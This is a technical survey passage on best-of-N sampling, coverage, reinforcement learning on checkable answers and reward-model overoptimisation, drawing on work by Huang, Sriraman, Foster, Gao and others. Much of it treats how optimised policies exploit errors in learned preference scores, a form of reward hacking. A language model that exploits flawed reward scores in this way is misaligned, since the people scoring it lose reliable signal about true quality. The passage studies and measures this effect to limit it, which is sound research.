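Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that poor coverage limits every method of selecting a response. A method in their setting can draw any number of responses from the base model and see each one's score and base probability, but never its true reward. Let ε² be the mean squared difference between score and true reward over the base model's responses. For any base model and any C of at least 16 that some policy attains, there is a case with coverage no worse than C in which

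regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²).

If the good policy used for comparison always gives one response, and the base model gives that response with probability 0.01, then C = 100. If the preference model's mean squared error ε² is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, then C × ε² is 1 and the bound is 0.25. The optimised policy can therefore lose a quarter of the full range of true reward even though the preference model's scores are typically off by only 0.1.

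For example, suppose the base model writes 100 responses with equal probability. One has a true reward of 1 and the others 0, but the preference model scores them all 0. Its mean squared error is 0.01, because it is off by 1 on one response in a hundred. The selection method has no information that distinguishes the good response from the rest, so for some choice of the good response it returns that response at most 1% of the time. The regret is then at least 0.99, well above the bound.

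As in the rare-flaw example, errors on rare responses hardly affect the mean squared error, ε². When ε² is 0.01, the score of a response with probability 0.01 can be wrong by the whole range, but that of a response with probability 0.5 can be wrong by at most 0.14. The bound depends only on the product of C and ε², so better scores can make up for worse coverage, and vice versa. Raising the good response's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers the bound from 0.25 to 0.11, and so does cutting ε² from 0.01 to 0.002. A developer can therefore spend money either on more comparisons or on fine-tuning the base model with good example answers. In practice the two are not exactly interchangeable, because fine-tuning also changes the responses over which ε² is measured.

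Comparing against a policy closer to the base model also lowers the bound, since such a policy has a smaller C. Huang and colleagues describe a selection method whose regret matches the bound up to a constant factor, so the dependence on C × ε² can't be improved in general. But this is a worst-case result, and they note that squared error may make the bounds too cautious.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that squared error is a poor measure for learned preferences. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which response best-of-N returns, and comparisons never reveal a true numerical reward. Sriraman and Block instead measure the preference model by how often it misjudges pairs of base-model responses, and the policy by its win rate.

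These measures do not remove the need for coverage. In the case with 100 responses, the preference model's pairwise error is only 1%, counting a wrongly declared tie as half an error. Always giving the good response would win 99.5% of comparisons with the base model, while a method that can't identify it wins 50%. Sriraman and Block use a less strict measure of coverage, though, which counts only the part of the good policy's probability that exceeds M times the base model's. For a single good response with base probability 0.01 and M = 50, the threshold version gives 1 and their measure gives 0.5.

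### The cost of finding a rare response

Perfect scores would reduce the bound to zero, but someone would still have to draw the good response. If its base probability is p, N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To make this at most 5%, N must be about 3/p:

| Base probability of a good response | Draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | about 300 |
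| 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

Drawing three hundred samples may be practical for an important question, but drawing three million rarely is. Improving the preference model doesn't reduce the number of draws needed to produce a good response, so better scoring can make up for poor coverage only when good responses are common enough to appear among the samples.

### Why training needs coverage too

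During training, a policy can learn from moderately good responses and gradually move towards better ones, which might avoid this problem. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) examine how far this can help in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Their learner chooses responses, receives a noisy but unbiased reward for each, and tries to come close to the KL-penalised optimum. They count the rewards it requests separately from the responses it samples from the language model.

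They study a simple class of policies, which all have the form of the penalised optimum for some score that is a weighted sum of d known features. Even here, some problems require any algorithm to draw a number of samples of at least the order of

min{ C∞, exp(R/β) },

where C∞ is the uniform coefficient of the penalised optimum, taken over all prompts, and R is the largest possible reward. The second term is the limit on how much the penalised optimum can raise any response's probability. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it is about 22,000. A weaker penalty allows the optimum to rely on rarer responses, and finding those can cost more.

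Unlike the number of samples, the number of reward labels needed doesn't have to grow as coverage gets worse. Foster and colleagues cite XPO, a 2024 algorithm that explores deliberately and needs on the order of d²/(allowed shortfall)² labels, however poor the coverage. The labels can reveal which features a good response has even if the learner has never seen such a response. But the learner must still find a response with those features, and nobody knows an efficient way to carry out XPO's optimisation. Ordinary online DPO, which explores only by sampling from its current policy, can need as many labels as the lower bound on the number of samples.

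Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws many responses from the base model and searches them for informative ones to label. It needs few labels, and the number of responses it draws grows only polynomially with the coverage coefficient. They prove that this search at generation time matters, because no algorithm can be efficient in both labels and computation if it explores only with policies of the form being trained.

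Exploring one step at a time can further reduce the search needed, under stronger assumptions about how well the features describe the value of a partial response. If a good response requires 20 correct choices in a row and the base model makes each correctly half the time, it produces the whole response about once in a million attempts. But each correct choice is easy to find on its own if the learner can tell a good partial response from a bad one.

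These results hold even without errors in the preference model, since the learner receives the true reward on average. But they rely on worst-case problems and a simple class of policies, and a neural network may generalise from partial success in ways the theory doesn't describe.

### How pre-training produces coverage

A base model gets its coverage from the text it was trained on. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how this happens, using the threshold version of coverage. It shows that when a response is either right or wrong and the selector knows which, best-of-N with about N samples has a regret of the same order as the threshold measure at M = N. Good coverage at that threshold is therefore necessary and sufficient for low regret.

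Developers usually judge pre-training by cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the text that the model has to predict. Apart from a constant, this equals the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model, which is an average of log-ratios. The threshold measure instead asks how often the ratio is large. A low divergence does imply good coverage:

probability that the ratio is at least N ≤ KL / (log N − 1).

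The guarantee is usually too weak to be useful, because the divergence of whole responses tends to grow with their length. If the divergence is 10, N must be e¹⁰¹ to bring the right-hand side down to 0.1.

Coverage can be good even when the divergence is infinite. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 0.1% of the data and a training set of 1,000 examples contains none, which happens 37% of the time. The maximum-likelihood model gives that answer zero probability, so the divergence is infinite, but the threshold measure is only 0.001 because the model covers everything else. Chen and colleagues prove in more general settings that next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, and that the coverage guarantee doesn't worsen merely because responses are longer. The logarithm in the training loss helps because it heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability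 to text that appears in the data.

Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task followed this pattern. The divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to response length, while coverage stayed about the same. During training, the divergence fell steadily but coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N coverage better predicted whether any of N samples was correct. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest cross-entropy may therefore pick a poor starting point for best-of-N. Coverage can't be measured directly without knowing the true data distribution, so Chen and colleagues propose choosing checkpoints by a tournament between them.

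None of this helps unless the data contain good responses. Suppose 10% of the responses in the data are correct, and the model covers 1% of all responses in the data poorly at a threshold of N/10. Best-of-N then has a regret of up to about 0.1, because the poorly covered responses could all be correct and so make up a tenth of the correct responses. If only 1% of the responses were correct, a model with the same coverage could cover all of them poorly. The theory also assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly.

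### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, either by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests on code. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For the base model, pass@k directly measures coverage at a sampling budget of k.

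Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after this training on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

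Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256 because it moves probability between answers. Suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 16% and its pass@256 is 99.7%. If training changes the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.001, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 61%.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were merely guessing. They looked at 25 of the hardest problems that each model solved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. On a harder competition set, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Adding a small KL penalty didn't preserve coverage either.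 It left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. By contrast, a model trained to imitate answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 clearly outperformed its base model at every k.

How these algorithms learn partly explains the result. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the problem has no effect on the reward part of the update. With groups of eight, as in Yue and colleagues' runs, a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time gives no signal in 92% of groups. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) still lists this stagnation as a basic limitation of the method.

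One reply is that the training was too short. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The training used a small KL penalty and periodically replaced the penalty's reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so that the penalty did not hold the policy near its starting point. Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

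These gains show that long training can keep improving single answers, but the report doesn't compare the two models at large k, so it doesn't answer Yue and colleagues' argument. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format. On some harder kinds of puzzle, the model often made no meaningful progress, as we would expect if coverage were poor. The researchers attribute this to missing skills or background knowledge.

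Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence against a fixed limit. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved pass@128 when pre-training had not already covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Reinforcement learning brought no gain at large k on tasks the base model already solved. This may explain why Yue and colleagues, who tested standard mathematics and coding, found no gain, while some experiments on synthetic tasks showed one.

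*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build solutions that the base model lacked. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right with probability 0.3. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million, so 128 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises the probability per step to 0.9, the model solves the long problem 35% of the time. This training needs samples of correct steps, but not of a complete solution to the long problem. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that even simple combinations of steps can be unlearnable from a poor base model, because correct steps then lead to correct final answers too rarely to be rewarded.

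In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how to extend coverage on ordinary mathematics problems. Across five models, standard training lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points. In each of three rounds, they then picked 20 problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions and continued with reinforcement learning. The average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models' average. The teacher supplied information that the base model lacked, so the result supports Yue and colleagues on standard training. It also shows that a few examples can make further training productive.

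Much of the disagreement is about how many attempts to allow. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random text would contain a correct solution given enough attempts, so a problem is out of reach only for a given number of attempts, k. On present evidence, reinforcement learning can bring more problems within reach when the base model already gets the necessary steps right often enough to be rewarded, but standard training on familiar kinds of problem often doesn't.

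### From checkable answers to learned preferences

Pass@k measures only coverage, because a program that checks answers recognises a correct one whenever it appears. A preference model has to pick the correct answer out of the k samples, so when answers are either right or wrong, the success rate of best-of-k can't exceed pass@k and may be much lower. The base model's lead at k = 128 is therefore useful only to someone who can find the right answer among the 128 samples. With an unreliable preference model, the trained policy may be the better one to sample from, because more of its samples are correct.

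When every response in a group is bad, a right-or-wrong reward gives no signal, but learned scores usually still differ, so training continues. This helps if the higher-scoring responses are closer to a good one, as a partly correct explanation might be. If the differences are mostly noise, the policy learns something arbitrary, especially under GRPO.

Coverage may be less of an obstacle for everyday requests, which have many acceptable answers, than for competition mathematics. The pass@k experiments don't test this, because no program can count the acceptable answers to an open-ended request. Huang and colleagues' bound does apply directly to learned scores, and Foster and colleagues say their main algorithms extend readily to pairwise comparisons of responses.

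One remedy for poor coverage, long training with repeated changes of the reference model, takes the policy far from its starting point. A program that checks answers works just as well there, but a preference model fitted to the original base model's responses may not. The NVIDIA researchers chose checkable rewards partly to avoid policies that exploit a learned reward. The other remedy, fine-tuning on good example answers, raises coverage without using the scores, but the preference model then has to score responses that were rare when its comparisons were collected.

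## When is picking the best of N samples good enough?

A short formula gives the probability that best-of-N returns each response, so researchers can trace how a preference model's errors affect the output more fully than they can for a trained policy. Two papers that do this seem to disagree. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can fall well short of the best attainable policy, whatever N the developer chooses, while Sriraman and Block prove that with a well-chosen N it is close to the best that any selection method can do.

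Both analyses take one prompt at a time and rely on the fact that best-of-N can return a response only if it appears among the N draws. A response with base probability p is therefore returned with probability at most N × p, so an error that is rare among base-model samples can become at most N times as common in the output.

### Expected true reward as N grows

Huang and colleagues judge the policy by its expected true reward and the preference model by ε², its mean squared error on the base model's responses. Over the responses that best-of-N returns, the mean squared error can rise to at most Nε², so the average absolute error is at most √(Nε²). A small N carries a different risk, because the samples may include nothing as good as what a good policy would write. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and C is the good policy's average coverage coefficient, then

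regret ≲ C log(1/ε)/N + √(Nε²),

provided that N is at least a constant multiple of C log(1/ε). The sign ≲ hides a constant factor. The table shows the shape of the bound for C = 10 and ε = 0.01, without the constants and the logarithm.

| N | Search term, C/N | Error term, √(Nε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

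N sets how hard the method searches, and it is also the only limit on how strongly the method can favour responses that the preference model overrates. So a developer cannot search harder without loosening that limit.

The loss from best-of-N can actually grow with N, as the error term does. Suppose the base model writes a flawed response with probability 1/2,500. Every other response has a true reward of 0.5 and a score of 0.5, while the flawed one has a true reward of 0 and a score just above 0.5. The mean squared error is 0.25/2,500, so ε, its square root, is 0.01. Best-of-2,500 returns the flawed response 63% of the time and loses 0.32 in true reward on average. Huang and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently large N, there is a case with good coverage where the regret is on the order of √(Nε²), up to logarithmic factors.

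The two terms balance when N is of order (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives regret of order (Cε²)^(1/3). The lower bound for any method, from the previous section, is of order (Cε²)^(1/2). If C is close to 1 and ε is 0.001, these come to 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues prove that better analysis cannot close this gap, because for every N there is a case with small C in which best-of-N has regret of order ε^(2/3). The bad case may depend on N, so a different N might have worked well in it. But no rule for choosing N from C and ε alone always reaches the best attainable rate.

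Tuned best-of-N reaches that rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when the uniform coverage coefficient C∞ is no larger than C. The search term then shrinks like exp(−N/C∞), so an N of about C∞ log(1/ε) is enough. Questions with right or wrong answers meet this condition. If the base model answers correctly with probability p, both coefficients are 1/p for the policy that gives only the base model's correct answers, in their original proportions. For p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, N is about 46 and the two terms add to 0.08, compared with 0.19 at the best N in the table. When answer quality is a matter of degree, C∞ can be exponentially larger than C.

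### Separating search from caution

Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, in which N controls only the search and a separate number β controls the caution. It aims at the policy π that maximises

(expected score under π) − β × (C(π) − 1)/2,

where C(π) is the policy's own average coverage coefficient. The charge rises steeply when a policy concentrates on responses that the base model rarely writes. The best policy multiplies each base probability by the weight

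w(y) = max(0, (score of y − λ)/β),

with λ set so that the new probabilities add up to one. The weight grows in a straight line with the score, whereas the weight in the KL-penalised optimum grows exponentially. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ at which w averages 1 over these responses. Sorting the scores makes this fast.
3. Compute M = (highest possible score − λ)/β, the largest weight that any response can have.
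4. Go through a fresh batch of N responses, accept each with probability w/M, and return the first one accepted. If all N fail, return one more sample from the base model.

In the running example, R0, R1 and R2 have base probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and scores of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 0.5 and a large N, λ is −0.15 and the weights are 0.3, 2.3 and 4.3. The algorithm accepts 7% of R0 draws, 53% of R1 draws and every R2 draw. It returns R0, R1 and R2 with probabilities of 0.21, 0.575 and 0.215, and takes 4.3 draws on average.

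The straight-line weights matter most for rare, overrated responses. In the earlier example, a flaw had base probability 0.001 and scored 7β above all the other responses, and the KL-penalised optimum returned it 52% of the time. With the straight-line weights, the flaw gets a weight of about 8, so the policy returns it 0.8% of the time.

A short argument explains why this penalty suits squared error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the preference model can misjudge the expected reward of any policy π by at most √(C(π)ε²), which is never more than βC(π)/2 + ε²/(2β). The part that depends on the policy is what the penalty already charges for. Comparing the penalised optimum with a good policy whose coefficient is C then gives

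regret ≤ √(Cε²) + βC/2 + ε²/(2β).

Setting β = ε/√C reduces the right-hand side to 2√(Cε²), which matches the lower bound up to a constant. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.06.

N does not appear in this bound, because drawing more samples only brings the output closer to the target policy. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/β draws, up to a logarithmic factor, or about 300 in this example. Huang and colleagues also prove that any method needs on the order of 1/ε samples to reach the best rate. True reward can still fall as N grows if the algorithm starts out doing better than its guarantee, but it cannot fall below the guarantee. However, the best β depends on C and ε, which a developer does not know.

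### Tests on mathematics and science questions

To compare the methods, Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and repeatedly drew smaller batches from them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, they used OASST, a preference model with 1.4 billion parameters. As N increased, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, although the average score kept rising. With InferenceTimePessimism and a tuned β, accuracy did not decline in this way.

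The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base model, with a budget of 8,192 samples per question.

| Base model | Method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Best-of-N | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini | InferenceTimePessimism | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Best-of-N | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
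| Mistral-7B | InferenceTimePessimism | +4.2 | +25.4 | +57.3 | +53.2 |

The cautious method prevented real harm with OASST, the weakest of the four preference models. With ArmoRM, plain best-of-N did better than the cautious method even at this very large N, by more than ten points for Mistral-7B. When high scores are reliable, a cautious method needlessly gives up some of their benefit.

The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best β but fix N for best-of-N. They found that best-of-N performs about as well when N is tuned. They suspect this is because all the tasks have right or wrong answers, a setting where their theory predicts that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. The experiments therefore show the decline at large N, but not the gap that remains after tuning.

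### From wrong verdicts to win rate

Sriraman and Block judge the policy by its win rate against the base model. They judge the preference model by δ, the rate at which it misjudges pairs of base-model responses. Without ties, δ is one minus the preference model's accuracy on those pairs.

The factor of N connects these two measures. Take one response from best-of-N and one from the base model. The preference model judges such a pair wrongly with probability at most Nδ. By the preference model's own verdicts, best-of-N wins N/(N+1) of the comparisons if all scores are distinct. Therefore

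true win rate ≥ N/(N+1) − Nδ.

With δ = 1%, this bound guarantees a win rate of 76% at N = 4, 81% at N = 9 and 67% at N = 30, but nothing at N = 100. The guarantee is highest when N is about 1/√δ − 1.

The bound exceeds 50% for some N only if δ is below 1/12, which means the preference model's verdicts must be above about 92% accurate. Preference models usually agree with labellers less often than that. But labellers also contradict one another, and δ counts disagreements with the true reward, so the relevant accuracy may be higher than the measured one. The bound also assumes the most damaging arrangement of errors, and best-of-N often does much better.

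For regret against a good policy, write E(M) for their coverage measure from the previous section, the part of the good policy's probability that exceeds M times the base model's. Sriraman and Block prove that

regret ≲ Nδ log(1/δ) + E(N/log(1/δ)).

As in Huang and colleagues' bound, one term grows with N and the other shrinks, but here tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. For any selection method, there is a case in which the regret is at least on the order of the minimum of Mδ + E(M) over M. The proof takes a set of responses that both the base model and the method rarely produce, and raises their true reward without changing their scores. A good policy favours those responses, but a selection method cannot identify them from the scores. The theorem assumes that no single response has positive probability, which is a reasonable idealisation for long answers but not for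 one-word ones.

Best-of-N still gets worse in this setting when N is too large, and Sriraman and Block offer a simple remedy. Their variant draws N responses, keeps the N/M with the highest scores (rounding up), and returns one of these at random. As N grows, it approaches a random draw from the top-scoring 1/M of the base model's responses. It cannot raise any response's probability by much more than a factor of M, so its regret has the bound

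regret ≲ E(M) + Mδ + 1/N.

With δ = 1%, M = 7 and a large N, the same reasoning as before guarantees a win rate of about 86%. In an earlier example, a flawed response with a quality of −10 appeared with probability 0.001 and received the top score, so best-of-1,000 returned it 63% of the time. Picking at random from the top ten of 1,000 samples returns it about 10% of the time, and so does picking from the top 1% of a larger batch. Random picking raises the average true reward from −5.1 to about 1.4. The developer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual method when developers don't need to raise N freely.

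These guarantees weaken when the opponent is not the base model. If the opponent writes some responses up to L times as often as the base model, the error term grows by a factor of L. Many chat benchmarks compare a policy with a strong model such as GPT-4, and L could be very large for long answers.

### Why the two results are compatible

A small scoring error adds little to squared error, even if it reverses the order of two responses, whereas pairwise error counts every reversal in full, however close the two responses are. If most responses are nearly equal in quality, a little noise in the scores reorders them while barely affecting squared error.

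When a flaw occurs once in 2,500 samples, ε is only 0.01 and δ only 0.08%. But at N = 2,500 the product Nδ is 2, so Sriraman and Block's bound gives no guarantee about the policy that Huang and colleagues warn against on theoretical grounds.

The measures of success differ too. Huang and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism for expected true reward, but Sriraman and Block consider win rate. Sriraman and Block prove that the win-rate regret of InferenceTimePessimism, even at its best β, can be any number of times larger than that of their own variant at its best M. For example, suppose that 99.9% of responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.001 and get correct scores. The remaining 0.1% are the worst responses, but the preference model scores them 1. InferenceTimePessimism distinguishes between the correctly scored responses only if β is tiny, and it then heavily favours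 the overrated ones, so no β gives it a win rate above 50%. Picking at random from the top 5% by score wins about 96% of comparisons, because only one in fifty of those responses is overrated. However, the expected true rewards of all these policies are within 0.001 of each other, so InferenceTimePessimism loses almost nothing by that measure.

A policy can likewise have a high win rate but a very low average true reward. In the example with a flaw of quality −10, best-of-100 wins about 90% of its comparisons with the base model. If the flaw's quality were −1,000, the preference model's accuracy and the policy's win rate would not change, but the average true reward would fall from 1.3 to about −93.

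Sriraman and Block prove a version of this for any selection method. In their construction, the preference model gives the same top score to a group of responses with total base probability 1/M. They make a small part of the group worthless, choosing the responses the method favours most, and give the rest a true reward of c. The pairwise error stays small, but the regret grows in proportion to c.

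This proof relies on true rewards having no upper limit. If they lie between 0 and 1, a low pairwise error δ gives some protection. The top 1/M of responses by score may differ from the top 1/M by true reward. If a share s of all base-model responses is in the true top group but not the scored one, an equal share is in the scored group but not the true one. Apart from ties, the preference model misranks every pair with one response from each share, so s is at most about √δ. Choosing the top group by score instead of by true reward therefore lowers expected reward by at most about M√δ. This protection is weak, because with M = 10, limiting the loss to about 0.1 requires 99.99% accuracy.

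The two results don't conflict when answers are either right or wrong. A policy's win rate against the base model is then one half plus half its gain in accuracy, so both papers measure the same thing, and both find that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. When quality is graded, which result to rely on depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. Win rate counts a dangerous answer and a slightly dull one as equal losses, so a developer who worries about rare, very harmful responses should give more weight to Huang and colleagues' analysis.

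### Softer selection and repeated answers

Soft best-of-N keeps some randomness in the final choice. It draws N responses and returns one with probability proportional to exp(score/τ). A τ near zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large τ gives a random sample from the base model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports from both theory and experiments that this smoothing reduces overoptimisation, especially when the preference model is poor.

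As N grows with τ fixed, soft best-of-N approaches the KL-penalised optimum with β = τ, so its output stops shifting towards higher scores. But it then has the same exponential weights as that optimum. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the KL-penalised optimum can miss the best attainable rate whatever the value of β.

The error measure that Aminian and colleagues use reflects this weakness. They replace the mean squared error with

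τ log( average of exp((true reward − score)²/τ) ),

which gives large errors much more weight. Suppose that the preference model is wrong by 1 on a response with base probability 0.001 and exactly right on all others. The mean squared error is 0.001, but at τ = 0.1 their measure is 0.31. A bound stated in this measure therefore promises little when the preference model badly overrates even a rare response.

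When many samples end in the same answer, as in mathematics, how often an answer appears indicates how likely the base model is to give it. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this to decide when to trust the score. It discards every answer that makes up less than a share α of the N samples, then returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. An answer with base probability of at least α can be misjudged by at most ε/√α, so the threshold limits the harm from overrated answers. If the single correct answer has base probability 1/C and α is slightly below that, the regret is of the order of √(Cε²) plus the preference model's error on the correct answer. This guarantee does not get worse as N increases.

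Majority voting returns the most common answer regardless of its score, so it fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Di and colleagues compared the methods on 500 competition mathematics problems, with 500 samples per problem from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Best-of-N solved 83.6%, majority voting 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on α. On a harder set of problems, best-of-N tended to get worse as N rose from 100 to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority stayed about level.

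The improvement over majority voting is at most one point, and a high threshold discards correct answers that the base model rarely finds. The method also needs answers that recur. Long open-ended responses almost never repeat word for word, so applying it to them would require a way to group responses that give the same answer.

### Choosing N when the true reward is unseen

A developer can't tell from the preference model's scores that N is too large, because the win rate measured by that model keeps rising with N even if it ranks responses at random. The formulas for the best N don't help either, because they require C, ε or δ. The developer therefore needs some judgements from outside the preference model, either from people or from a program that checks answers. A stronger preference model is cheaper than people, but it may share the errors of the one under test.

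One set of judgements can serve for many values of N. The developer draws a pool of n responses to each prompt and ranks them by score. Best-of-N applied to a random subset of the pool returns the response ranked j-th with probability

If n responses are ranked by the preference model, the probability that the response ranked j-th is the best of N drawn at random without replacement is (number of ways to choose N − 1 responses from the n − j ranked below it) / (number of ways to choose N from n).

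The average judged quality of the responses, weighted by these probabilities, estimates the policy's quality for any N up to n. Few responses need judging. With a pool of 1,000 and N = 100, best-of-N returns one of the top ten about 65% of the time and one of the top fifty more than 99% of the time.

With 400 independent comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of up to 2.5 percentage points, too large to separate neighbouring values of N. Among values that perform about equally well, the smallest is the sensible choice because it uses the least compute and multiplies rare errors the least. The win rate is also an average over prompts, and Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know the N at which performance starts to decline for each prompt. Setting β in InferenceTimePessimism requires similar judgements, but they found β easier to tune because performance at a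 fixed β hardly fell as N grew.

Developers can also benefit from judging some outputs at a much larger N than they plan to use. In the example where a flaw has probability 0.001, a small test at N = 10 would probably miss it, but ten judged outputs at N = 1,000 would almost certainly reveal it.

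## How far can a policy be trained against the scores before it gets worse?

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022, using a large gold model in place of labellers and optimising against smaller preference models. As the policy moved away from the base model, the preference model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

### Two curves and their peaks

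Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the base model. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ by method, and this β is not the penalty weight of earlier sections. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial. They tested the best-of-N formula by choosing it using data up to N = 1,000 and then correctly predicting the gold score up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

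The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with height β exp(α/β − 1). Each curve has the same shape around its peak whatever its constants. The table gives the gold score as a share of its highest value.

| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL, relative to the peak | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
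|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 9 | −3.00 | −0.30 |

Best-of-N seems to decline faster than reinforcement learning, but its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. If the gold score peaked at N = 150, where the divergence is about 4, the whole gain would disappear only at a divergence of 16, or about 24 million samples. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, and without a penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

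The two methods therefore use KL divergence very differently, and Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare how hard different methods have optimised. When they plotted the gold score against the preference model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

The KL distances on the best-of-N curve come from a formula that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be only an upper bound. The measured decline is also much gentler than the worst case in later theory. In the bounds for best-of-N, the possible loss grows with √N, and so exponentially with the KL divergence, whereas the fitted curve falls only roughly in proportion to it.

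### What moves the peak

Policies could be optimised further against larger preference models before the gold score fell. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training pairs, the fitted β fell smoothly as the preference model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes. When α is fixed, a modest fall in β can move the peak in gold score to a much higher KL divergence. If α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7 to 20, but raises the gold score there by only about a third, from 1.36 to 1.79.

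More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the constants followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times didn't. There was weak evidence that preference models with equal validation loss are equally robust, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

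The size of the policy had surprisingly little effect on how far it could be trained before its gold score fell. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Random noise in the scores wastes part of the optimisation, which lowers α but doesn't make the gold score fall. Most of the fall, and hence β, they attribute to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the preference model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

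### The same hump in direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that policies trained with DPO can also get worse when optimised too far, even though DPO never queries a separate preference model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO (which has a logistic loss), IPO (squared loss) and SLiC (hinge loss). They tried seven penalty weights for each combination of model size and method, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

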